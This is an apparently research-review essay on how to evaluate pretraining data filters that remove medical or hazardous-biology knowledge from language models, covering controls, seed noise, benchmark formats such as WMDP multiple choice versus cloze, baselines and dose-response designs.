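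The researchers tried two ways of keeping the model from learning the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from seeing them in use. Removal prevents that by replacing each flagged token with a single placeholder token, which the model is also not trained to predict, but it leaves sentences with missing words.

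Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training 521-million-parameter models on text filtered each way, at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They measured the loss on medical papers, where they wanted it to be high, and on biology papers, where they wanted it to stay low. At the same medical loss, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower biology loss. The researchers had cleaned the test papers with the same labelling method they used to train the token filter, which may slightly favour token filtering.

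Exam scores don't have that problem, and they support the same conclusion. At 1.8 billion parameters, the models trained with token filtering scored lower than the document-filtered model on two of three medical exams and about the same on the retained subjects. Their written answers were also worse. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, while the token-filtered model trained with loss masking gave the causes as "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". The filter's definition of medicine did not include psychology, so text on that subject stayed in the training data.

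Glarou and Jaggi's results are less favourable to token filtering. In their models, which ranged from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, token filtering raised the loss on medical exam answers by 1.7 to 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also caused an unwanted rise in the loss on biology answers that was 1.6 to 2.3 times as large. They report these losses for only one setting of each kind of filter at each model size. A document filter strict enough to match token filtering's medical loss might have damaged biology even more, so their figures neither confirm nor contradict the sweep.

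### Checks before training

Training costs far more than filtering, so it makes sense to look for mistakes in the filter before training. The easiest check is to read a sample of what it removed. Chen and colleagues did this and found that the flagged documents matched what they wanted to remove. However, this check can reveal only false positives. The documents a filter misses are in the text it kept, where they may be so rare that a small sample contains none.

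Suppose a filter flags 5 percent of all documents and 40 percent of those are targets. The targets it caught then make up 2 percent of the collection. If researchers read 300 random documents from the kept text and find no targets, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the kept documents are targets. The filter could still have missed almost half as many targets as it caught, which would put its recall at about 68 percent. To establish a recall of about 95 percent, they would have to read 3,000 documents without finding a target. They can reduce the reading somewhat by sampling more heavily from documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, as long as they also sample the rest.

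A large model can label far more documents than a person can, but someone has to check its labels. Glarou and Jaggi labelled 300 documents by hand to do this, and their labelling model reached an F1 of 0.89 against those labels. The model's mistakes will affect any recall figure based on its labels.

The sample should also cover several genres, with recall reported separately for each. A filter built from scientific papers may catch nearly all papers but miss lecture transcripts, forum posts and exam questions. If most of the test documents are papers, overall recall will still look high. Rewritten papers like those of O'Brien and colleagues help cover other genres, but they are still synthetic text.

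Testing classifiers on real text seems worthwhile. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Rathi and Radford had real web pages to test their token classifiers on, drawn from the same collection as the training text. They filtered the training text with each classifier, set to remove exactly 20 percent of tokens, and trained models on the results. The classifiers that scored higher on the test pages generally made better filters.

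## Keeping everything but the filter the same

A filter that removes 8 percent of the training text leaves less to train on, and replacing the removed text also changes the model. Researchers can either add text that the baseline was not trained on or repeat some of the remaining text. The filter therefore can't be the only difference between the two models, and researchers have to choose which other differences to accept.

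### Filling the gap

Both models should at least get the same amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues matched the number of tokens, while Chen and colleagues matched the number of examples. If an example is a whole document, two models can train on the same number of examples but different numbers of tokens. Suppose the flagged documents are unusually long and make up 5 percent of the documents but 10 percent of the tokens. Replacing each one with a kept document of average length would cut the filtered model's training tokens by about 5 percent.

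Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text by starting from a larger pool than they needed. No document has to appear twice, and a developer with text to spare would probably do the same. But the filtered model is then trained on harmless documents that the baseline never sees. If some of these contain useful chemistry or mathematics, they can raise the scores on retained knowledge and hide collateral loss. The extra text will also add a few residual documents, which are target documents that the filter misses.

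Repeating kept documents adds no new text. The filtered pretraining text in *Alignment Pretraining* had 453.5 billion distinct tokens, and random repeats brought it up to 500 billion. The filtered model was therefore trained on less varied text than the baseline, and it was trained on each kept document about 1.1 times on average. Any target text that the filter missed was also repeated, so the filtered model was trained on it about 10 percent more often than the baseline was. This makes filtering look slightly less effective than it is.

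The third option is to replace the removed documents with documents on nearby subjects that a classifier has reviewed and cleared, as O'Brien and colleagues did in midtraining for their weakly filtered model. The substitutes maintain the share of scientific text, but they can teach part of the target, and they will include any target documents that the classifier wrongly cleared. The model may also have read these documents unusually often. About 4.4 percent of the midtraining documents had been flagged and then cleared, and the researchers had to replace 4.96 percent. If the substitutes came from the same mixture, each cleared document appeared a little more than twice on average.

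That makes one of the study's results hard to interpret. The weak filter did less harm than the strong one on MMLU, the general exam. This may be because it removed less, or because the extra science made up for what it removed.

Repeating the remaining text seems the best way to measure what models learn from the removed text, because it adds no other source of knowledge. Drawing replacement text from a larger pool is better for a developer deciding whether to filter, since it matches what the developer would do. The choice is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop on the target exam, but it matters much more for the claim that filtering did no harm elsewhere, which often depends on differences of about a point.

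### Order, schedule and later stages

Removing documents also disturbs the order of the rest. Training software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, so a single removal can shift every cut that follows. Some programs also shuffle the documents first. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) points out that with GPT-NeoX, the software O'Brien and colleagues also used, a new shuffle changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. *Alignment Pretraining* gives reshuffling as a possible reason why its models with added text did worse on general tests. Researchers can prevent most of this by replacing each flagged document, in the same position, with one of the same length. The loss masking that Rathi and Radford tried also preserves the order, because the flagged tokens stay in place.

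The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, has to follow the same schedule in both runs. O'Brien and colleagues lowered it from 0.0003 to 0.000012 over 119,209 pretraining steps, then raised it again for midtraining and lowered it to zero. The schedule is set for a fixed number of steps, so a filtered run that stops early for lack of text misses the end of the descent, when a model's scores usually improve and settle. Comparing a finished model with a checkpoint (a saved copy) from the middle of another run is unfair for the same reason.

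Midtraining needs a separate check because its text comes from several sources in fixed proportions, which filtering can change. O'Brien and colleagues' mixture had 89 million documents, 31 million of them from a collection of academic papers. The strong filter removed about 8 million documents. If most of those were papers, the filtered model lost up to a quarter of its academic text, and repeating randomly chosen documents would not restore the balance. Reporting each source's share before and after filtering would show such a shift.

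In post-training, both models should get identical text, and that text should also have gone through the filter. Otherwise both may learn the target topic there, which would shrink the gap between them for reasons unrelated to pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* gave all four of its main models the same post-training. Post-training also adds randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with only the random seed changed, and found that scores varied between runs about twice as much as the test's usual error bar suggested.

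### Controls that most experiments lack

Even when two models are carefully matched, the filtered one may have changed because its training data lost the topic or because text was removed and replaced. Researchers can separate these two causes by training a control model on data with random text removed, as Dai and colleagues did for grammar, provided that they fill the gap the same way they did for the filtered model.

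Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in a different kind of experiment. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model learn language. The warm-up added 500 training steps, which could have improved the scores by themselves, so they gave some models a warm-up of the same length on ordinary text. At each of three model sizes, these controls scored on average within 0.4 points of models with no warm-up, while models trained on brackets beat the controls by 1.0 to 1.1 points.

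Random removal spreads the loss across every subject, whereas a filter removes a lot of text from one. To test whether this difference matters, researchers would need a topic-removal control, which is a model trained without an equally large body of text on an unrelated subject. That subject should be technical, such as economics or materials science, because the biology filter removes mostly technical prose. If the control lacked football reports instead, the two models' training data would differ in style as well as in topic.

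With both controls, the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU would be much easier to explain. If the random-removal model also lost 1.7 points, the refilling would be the likely cause. If only the topic-removal model matched the drop, losing any large block of technical writing would seem to hurt. If neither model matched it, the loss would probably be specific to biology. Neither the models O'Brien and colleagues released nor the four main models in *Alignment Pretraining* include either control, and Chen and colleagues describe only filtered and unfiltered pairs.

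The other missing control is to repeat the same training with a different seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. These include the model's starting parameters and usually the order of the text. Repeated runs show how much scores can differ when only the seed changes.

### Reading a one-point change

In O'Brien and colleagues' main comparison of filters, scores on LAMBADA, the last-word test, range from 47.08 to 54.05 percent across the unfiltered baseline and four filtered models, even though the test has nothing to do with biology. The test has about 5,150 passages, so the choice of passages could explain a gap of about two points between equally able models, but not the seven-point range seen here.

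The baseline scores 47.08 percent in that comparison but 51.87 percent in the table on extra exam practice, even before the practice. Different test settings are unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers say they used a standard testing program's default settings unless they specified otherwise, and the weakly filtered model scores almost the same in both tables (54.05 and 54.10). The baseline's MMLU and HellaSwag scores also differ between the tables, by 0.8 and 0.5 points. The second table may have used another copy of the baseline, perhaps a different checkpoint, but that is a guess.

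The choice between the two figures changes the conclusion. All four filtered models beat the baseline if its score is 47.08, which looks like a small benefit of filtering, but only one does if it is 51.87. The choice also changes the average over the four general tests (MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag). The following recalculation gives each filtered model's difference from the baseline in points, keeping the other scores as they are in the main comparison.

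| Baseline's LAMBADA score | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| 47.08% | −0.5 | +1.8 |
| 51.87% | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| LAMBADA left out | −0.8 | +0.1 |

The strong filter lowers the general-ability average by half a point or by more than three times that, depending on one number for one model. The weak filter's apparent gain almost disappears without LAMBADA. A one-point change in this average is therefore not good evidence of harm or benefit.

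Some of the variation may be a real effect of the midtraining text. The two models with weakly filtered midtraining scored 54.05 and 51.81 on LAMBADA, and the two with strongly filtered midtraining scored 47.29 and 48.86. The replacement documents could explain this, but with four models the same split would occur by chance one time in six. LAMBADA scores certainly change easily. Only 36 million tokens of extra exam practice, less than a hundredth of one percent of the original training, raised the baseline to 61.58 percent and the weakly filtered model to 61.73. The gap between them almost disappeared, so it probably didn't reflect a lasting difference in how well they follow a passage.

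LAMBADA is noisy in other experiments too. Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked the difference in score between paired models at several checkpoints. The standard deviation of that difference was between 0.4 and 2.9 points on LAMBADA, depending on the pair, and never more than 0.7 on HellaSwag.

### How much identical runs differ

The models closest in size to O'Brien and colleagues' are those in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, in the same order, and varied only the starting parameters. The table gives the standard deviation between runs for some of their tests. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and the last column doubles that to give a rough limit on the difference that chance alone would produce.

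| Test | Standard deviation between runs | Rough limit for two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 0.41 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.80 | 2.3 |
| COPA (cause and effect, 100 questions) | 2.15 | 6.1 |

By this measure, the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU is borderline. A result of "no change" is also weak evidence, because there could be a true loss of more than a point even when a single pair of models has equal MMLU scores. The measure probably understates the noise in filtering experiments, which also change the order of the text. It is also imperfect for MMLU because Madaan and colleagues' models still scored close to chance on that exam. The drops of 7.6 and 11.9 points on the biology exam are well beyond anything in the table except perhaps COPA.

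Results from smaller models are mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the starting parameters and the order of the text. Most runs of the same size ended with similar scores, but two of the ten at 410 million did much worse after sudden jumps in their loss. A researcher who trained only one model at that size could have ended up with one of those two. Runs with similar overall scores also often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between pairs of runs was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A list of the questions that a filtered model gets wrong and its baseline gets right is therefore weak evidence of what the filter removed.

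*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found more variation. The accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied by 2 to 4 percent across eight seeds. Scores still varied substantially when the order of the text was fixed, although HellaSwag was fairly stable. Seed noise clearly depends on the test, so these results don't give one figure for it. They suggest that researchers should judge collateral loss on the steadier tests and give little weight to the rest. Madaan and colleagues found that a cloze version of MMLU varied less than half as much between runs as the usual version.

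Testing several filter thresholds can also reveal noise. If filtering really lowers a score, the loss should grow fairly steadily as the filter gets stricter. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks more like chance than an effect of filtering.

### What a repeat costs

O'Brien and colleagues put one complete run of their 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 15,600 hours on an H100 chip. *Alignment Pretraining* gives about 20,000 hours for a model of the same size. If s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the researchers want to detect, each side of the comparison needs roughly

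n = 8 × (s / d)²

runs for a true difference of d to equal two standard errors. For a one-point change on MMLU, with s at 0.57, that is three runs a side, or 94,000 to 120,000 chip-hours altogether. Even then, the experiment would detect a true one-point loss only about half the time. For a test with a standard deviation of two points, it would take 32 runs a side and at least a million chip-hours.

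Adding both missing controls, with three seeds each, would bring the MMLU experiment to twelve runs. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, those would cost about $470,000 to $600,000. O'Brien and colleagues' contract for all their pretraining was $476,000, so they would have had to spend the entire budget on one filter. They tried several filters instead, and all four filtered models in the main comparison scored far below the baseline on the biology exam. That gives some protection against one filtered model scoring low by chance. It gives much less protection against the baseline's score being unusual by chance, because they compared every filtered model with the same baseline.

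Researchers can repeat the experiment with smaller models to check that an effect is real, although the amount of noise may be different in a larger model. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web pages, compared two versions of its training text using five seeds each at 400 million parameters. The worst run on the better text beat the best run on the other, so the difference was clearly not luck at that size. The study did not repeat its larger runs because of the cost.

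A single run also contains some information about noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between those runs also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of one run. Researchers can therefore identify noisy tests without training again, and can average scores over the last few checkpoints to reduce the noise. However, late checkpoints share the same starting parameters and most of the same training, so the variation between them may understate the variation between independent runs.

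### When a shortcut is fair

Filtering only the midtraining text takes much less compute because both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint. In O'Brien and colleagues' setup, midtraining is one eleventh of the total, or about 1,400 chip-hours, so eleven midtraining runs use about as much compute as one full run. This makes repeated seeds and both controls practical. The shared start also removes some of the noise. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90 percent trained and finished it three times on different text. The average score varied by only about 0.1 points, although one test moved by 1.7. This measures only the noise from the last tenth of training.

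A comparison that filters only the midtraining text is fair if the question is what that text adds. It is also a reasonable substitute for a full run if the target topic hardly appears in the pretraining text. Otherwise both models learn the topic before the filter starts. In the biology experiment, the unfiltered model had almost reached its final cloze score by the end of pretraining, so a midtraining filter would have come too late to prevent most of that learning.

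The other shortcut is to use another group's finished model as the unfiltered baseline. *Alignment Pretraining* applied new midtraining to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered pretraining checkpoint, which saved most of the compute for a run. This is fair if the new filtered model uses the same source text, software, architecture, token budget and learning-rate schedule, and ideally the same starting parameters. Matching only the number of parameters is not enough. Even a well-matched checkpoint is still a single run, and if it happened to turn out badly, every study that uses it as a baseline will overestimate its own filter's benefit.

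## Choosing the baseline and the test

The same drop in score can look large or small depending on the baseline. In the paired runs at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues found that filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous topics from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This drop of 2.9 points is about 9 percent of the unfiltered model's accuracy, and 33 percent of its margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues lead with the 33 percent figure and give the chance level beside it, so readers need not be misled. But someone who wanted to play down the result could say, just as accurately, that the filtered model gets 91 percent as many questions right as the unfiltered one.

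### What the percentages measure

The 33 percent figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the filtered model lost. Chance is 25 percent, and Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent while its filtered model scored 30.8 percent. The filtered model therefore retained (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25), or two thirds, of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy.

Suppose a language model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses randomly at the rest. With four options, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's unfiltered model could answer 11.6 percent of the questions and the filtered one 7.7 percent, a drop of about a third. Real models also have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will be right half the time, and the formula then gives k = 1/3, the same as for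 a model that can answer a third of the questions and guesses at the rest.

The table applies the three calculations to Anthropic's pair and to the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues on their two versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share of raw accuracy lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dangerous-topic questions | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 9% | 33% |
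| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 7.6 | 18% | 42% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.9 | 33% | all of it |

The 33 percent in the first row means that the model has lost a third of its measurable knowledge, but the same figure in the last row describes a model that has lost all of it.

Chen and colleagues used a different scale for prose and computer code, where there is no chance level to subtract. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and defined the score as 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity. The filtered model's score of 0.67 on the dangerous questions reflected a loss of 2.9 points on an exam. The same score on the perplexity scale would mean that perplexity had risen by a third, which is a far more serious deterioration. The graphs plot one kind of score against the other, but equal distances on the two axes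 do not mean equal damage.

### Why multiple choice and cloze disagree

The strongly filtered model keeps 58 percent of the baseline's margin above chance on multiple choice but none of it on cloze, probably because only multiple choice lets it compare the options. A model that knows a little about viruses can discard an option that makes no sense, or choose the one that sounds most like a textbook.

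*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that cloze tests can conflate how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. A right answer in unusual words may score lower than a wrong one in common words, even if the model would have picked the right one from a list. Long answers are also at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers the total probability. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for length. Another correction divides the probability of the answer after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", to isolate the question's contribution. The corrections can favour different answers, so a cloze score also depends on which correction the researchers chose.

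The two biology tests don't contain the same questions, either. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that other models could guess from the options. The cloze version keeps those but leaves out 197 that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The contrast between 58 percent and nothing therefore reflects a change of questions as well as a change of format. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes a cleaner procedure, which scores the same questions in both formats and runs the lettered version again with the options in reverse order. A third format would help explain any remaining disagreement. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes a hybrid version in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the program scores the full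 text of each. If a filtered model did well on the hybrid and badly on cloze, that would mean seeing the options helped it.

A cloze score at chance is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, beats O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by nine points on robust multiple choice but scores about the same on cloze (36.15 percent against 36.34). Either Gemma is just better at multiple-choice tests, or it knows biology that the cloze test misses. In the second case, the test could also miss some of what the filtered model knows. The cloze score may well understate the filtered model's knowledge, although the multiple-choice score probably overstates it.

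### Shortcuts in the answer options

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the full WMDP-Bio exam. The unfiltered model scores 52.79 percent, only about seven points more, and both filtered models score below 46 percent. The filtered models evidently don't follow this rule consistently, but one that learned to would gain several points without learning any virology.

Something like this may have happened with WMDP's companion exam on cybersecurity. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions after an attack meant to restore the suppressed knowledge. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven. With so few questions, this only hints that some of the apparent recovery was better guessing.

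O'Brien and colleagues found the guessable biology questions by showing three models only the answer options. The models scored 54.67, 51.38 and 50.12 percent, and all three got the same 405 questions right, which is 31.81 percent of the exam. Three blind guessers would all be right on only about 20 questions. Three models with these accuracies would all be right on about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so the models were probably using many of the same cues.

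O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own models on the two groups of questions, this time with the question text included. The retained shares, given in brackets, are calculated from those scores.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% (54%) | 41.16% (58%) |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% (50%) | 56.79% (66%) |
| 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% (53%) | 33.87% (49%) |

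The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than nine on the robust ones. If the shortcuts did not depend on biology, removing biology from the training text should have had little effect on the shortcut score. So for some of the 405 shortcut questions, knowing biology must help a model pick the right option even when it can't see the question. One asks what an enzyme does in influenza viruses, and the correct option is both the longest and the only one that fits how these viruses reproduce. Dropping such questions makes the exam harder to game, but it also discards some evidence of what the model knows.

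The robust version still has shortcuts. The best of the three guessers, Llama 3.3 70B, got about 696 answers right without seeing the questions. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 right out of the remaining 868, or 33.5 percent, which is nearly what the filtered models score when they can read the questions. If the floor were 33.5 percent rather than 25, the strong filter would have left about 20 percent of the baseline's margin above the floor, not 58. That floor is surely too high, because a model ten times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' presumably knows a good deal of biology. The filtered model's own score with the questions hidden would be a better floor.

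Some of what remains may lie outside the filter's target. *SHRED* (2026) searched the collections of papers that come with the WMDP exams for keywords of seven letters or more from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9 percent of the biology answers but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. It concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside the collections. This is a larger problem for cybersecurity, but a biology blocklist drawn from those papers may also miss some of what the exam tests.

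The choice of wrong answers can change the measured gap between models even when the test has no shortcuts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tested the same models on a hard version, with wrong answers close in meaning to the right one, and an easy version, with wrong answers picked at random. A model trained on Persian text without the subjects of the test facts scored 32.4 percent on the hard version and 42.4 percent on the easy one. Another, whose training text mentioned those subjects in neutral sentences, scored 28.0 and 35.2 percent. The gap between the two models was 4.4 points on the hard version and 7.2 on the easy one.

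### Practice with the format

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models extra exam practice and showed that lack of practice did not fully explain the filtered model's lower score. The practice raised the unfiltered model's score from 43.55 to 45.62 percent and the weakly filtered model's from 33.87 to 35.83. The gap in points hardly changed, but the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that the weakly filtered model retained rose from 48 to 53 percent, because adding about two points to both scores increases their ratio.

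The models had little to gain because their midtraining text already contained 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions and answers. Extra practice lowered their MMLU scores by two to three points, even though the practice questions came from MMLU's own training set. The check covered only one filtered model and one format, so it does not explain the gap between multiple choice and cloze.

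A multiple-choice test can fail completely if the model hasn't practiced the format. On practice-style questions kept out of training, Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models scored 23 percent before training on 122,000 examples and 66 percent after it. If the researchers had tested for medical knowledge before this training, the unfiltered model would probably have scored at chance too, and the filter would have appeared to do nothing. They also gave cloze tests to the models without the extra training. On both tests, the filtered models scored around chance on medicine and generally matched the baseline elsewhere. Because the two formats have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the result more convincing than either score alone.

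Neither format shows what a model could do with its knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the exam, acknowledges that a model may do equally well by memorising a fact or by understanding it. The exam also can't show whether a model would give useful help to someone planning an attack. Written answers come a little closer to showing what a model can do. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 grade replies to common health questions, and by its grading the token-filtered models' replies were about ten times less correct than the baseline's. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

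### Other baselines

The unfiltered model is the right baseline for finding out what the removed text taught. Other comparisons answer other questions.

Comparing a filtered model with smaller unfiltered ones lets researchers express the knowledge it lacks as an equivalent reduction in training compute. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes, plotted their loss on medical papers against training compute, and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered one. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that amount. For their largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, so the exams barely distinguished them. But the slowdown is based on how well a model predicts medical papers, so a slowdown of 7,000 doesn't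 mean the model is 7,000 times less useful to a patient or to someone planning a poisoning.

Using random removal instead of the full dataset as the baseline can change the sign of a result. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) tested two methods of removing probably mislabelled examples from Russian text collections. On one collection of 8,524 examples, models trained on data filtered by either method performed worse than a model trained on everything, but slightly better than one trained after the same number of examples were removed at random. According to the paper, beating random removal does not establish a filter's precision or recall.

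A control model trained on a random subset of the text should normally score close to the unfiltered model if both get the same amount of training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on five random subsets from each of three web collections, and accuracy differed little between subsets of the same collection.

Comparing a filtered model with a stronger public one makes the filter look much more effective than it is. OLMo 2 7B scores 58.29 percent on the robust biology questions, 23 points more than the strongly filtered model. The filtered model scores only 7.6 points below its own unfiltered baseline, and the rest of the gap comes from OLMo's longer and better training. The comparison is still useful for policy, because anyone can download OLMo, and a person looking for biological knowledge would use it instead of the filtered model, however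 well the filter worked.

### When the unfiltered model knows little

A filter can't remove knowledge that the model would never have acquired, which creates a floor effect when the unfiltered model scores close to chance. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 27 percent on 1,000 four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent on average. Even a perfect filter could lower its expected score by only two points, and random variation in which questions are on the exam could easily hide or double that difference. If the filtered model scores 26 percent, it has retained half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, but that fraction is almost meaningless with so much noise.

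*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in the training text. They deleted all the relevant documents for 100 questions in each group, about 30 percent of the text altogether, and trained the model again. The new model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the original model could hardly answer them either. This doesn't show that rare documents teach nothing, since a larger model might learn those facts from the same few documents and then do worse without them.

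Rathi and Radford's smaller unfiltered models were too weak for the medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. In early experiments, even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly after training on ordinary web pages, so the researchers switched to a more educational selection. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the estimate of a 33 percent loss from filtering is rather imprecise. If the reported uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score is a standard error, the loss could be anywhere from about 22 to 44 percent.

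Measuring loss instead of accuracy can reveal smaller effects. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* explains that accuracy doesn't improve when a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer unless that answer becomes the most probable one. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measured the loss on the text of the correct answer. Their document-filtered model, with only 113 million parameters, had a loss 1.39 higher than the unfiltered model's on medical answers, 0.49 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on general subjects. But this measure ignores the wrong answers. A model that assigns a low probability to all medical language will have a high loss on both right and wrong answers, and could still rank them correctly.

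### What to report

*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, argues that a model's exam score generally can't be interpreted without details of how the researchers ran the exam. A filtering experiment should report at least the raw scores of both models, the number of questions, the chance level, an interval for each score, and results in at least two formats, preferably on the same questions. Adding a score with the questions hidden would take little extra work.

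Raw scores matter because small discrepancies in them can change the share retained. O'Brien and colleagues report the strongly filtered model's robust score as 35.37 percent in one table and 34.68 percent in another, and the baseline's as 42.97 and 43.20 percent. The scores differ by six questions for the filtered model and two for the baseline, but this moves the share retained from 58 to 53 percent.

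The main results of that experiment would look like this, with approximate 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Test | Chance | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice, 868 questions | 25% | 42.97% (39.7 to 46.3) | 35.37% (32.2 to 38.6) | 58% (37 to 79) |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions | 25% | 36.34% (33.5 to 39.2) | 24.44% (21.9 to 27.0) | none (at most about 18) |

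The intervals for the share retained treat the two models' errors as independent. Researchers who have every answer could compare the models question by question and would probably get narrower intervals. None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

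## How strict the filter is and how much flagged text remains

A single matched pair shows what one filter did, but not whether a stricter filter would have removed more knowledge or a looser one would have worked as well. Researchers can test this with a dose-response design, in which they train several models at different filter thresholds and plot the scores for target and retained knowledge against the number of residual documents. If target knowledge falls steadily as residual documents become rarer, every improvement in the filter's recall helps, but if it stays high until almost none are left, only a filter with nearly perfect recall will reduce it much.

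Researchers know how many documents a filter removed, but usually not how many target documents it missed, so it is hard to measure how much target text the model still saw in training. For example, lowering a virology filter's threshold to make it stricter might remove another million documents, none of them about virology.

### Five filters for the same biology

O'Brien and colleagues used two main filters, the blocklist alone and the blocklist followed by the cautious classifier, and tried all four ways of assigning them to pretraining and midtraining. They also trained an "extra weak" model on text from which the classifier removed flagged documents only if they scored above 0.5, rather than 0.0105. This looser filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of the midtraining documents.

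The table shows the scores that EleutherAI lists for these models. The target average combines the two versions of the biology exam. The last column averages MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag, and leaves out LAMBADA, which is unstable.

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | Target average | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 59.0% |
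| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.02% | 29.37% | 33.70% | 58.8% |
| Cautious classifier | Blocklist alone | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 58.7% |
| Cautious classifier | Cautious classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 59.2% |
| Blocklist alone | Cautious classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 59.2% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 58.3% |

The four combinations in the grid have target averages between 29.90 and 30.97 percent, a range of about one point. Two equally knowledgeable models could score about three points apart just because of which exam questions were chosen, so the grid can't show which combination removes the most knowledge. The general scores show no clear trend either.

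The apparent plateau doesn't establish that strictness hardly matters beyond a certain point. All four combinations start with the same blocklist, so none of them could remove a target document that the blocklist missed. The classifier only returns documents that it rates as almost certainly harmless. The four models were therefore probably trained on similar numbers of residual documents, and differed mainly in how much harmless text they lost. The cloze scores are also within two points of chance, so that version of the exam could hardly have detected any further loss of knowledge.

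The extra weak filter is the only one that clearly gave a different dose, and its model was above the plateau. It scored higher than all four others on both versions of the exam, and its target average is 3.3 points above their mean. This filter removed only a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist alone but still produced 61 percent of the drop in the target average. Unfiltered training evidently taught the model much of what the exam tests through the documents that the classifier was most confident about.

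Removing more of the flagged documents also had an effect, which is harder to explain. The extra weak filter removed about 11 percent of the pretraining documents that the blocklist had flagged, which is also the share that Llama had labeled as targets in a sample. The classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels, so it may have removed roughly the documents that Llama would have labeled as targets. If so, the further drop under the stricter filters came from removing text that Llama would have labeled harmless. The classifier may instead have removed the right number of documents but many of the wrong ones. Without labels for the pretraining text, there is no way to tell.

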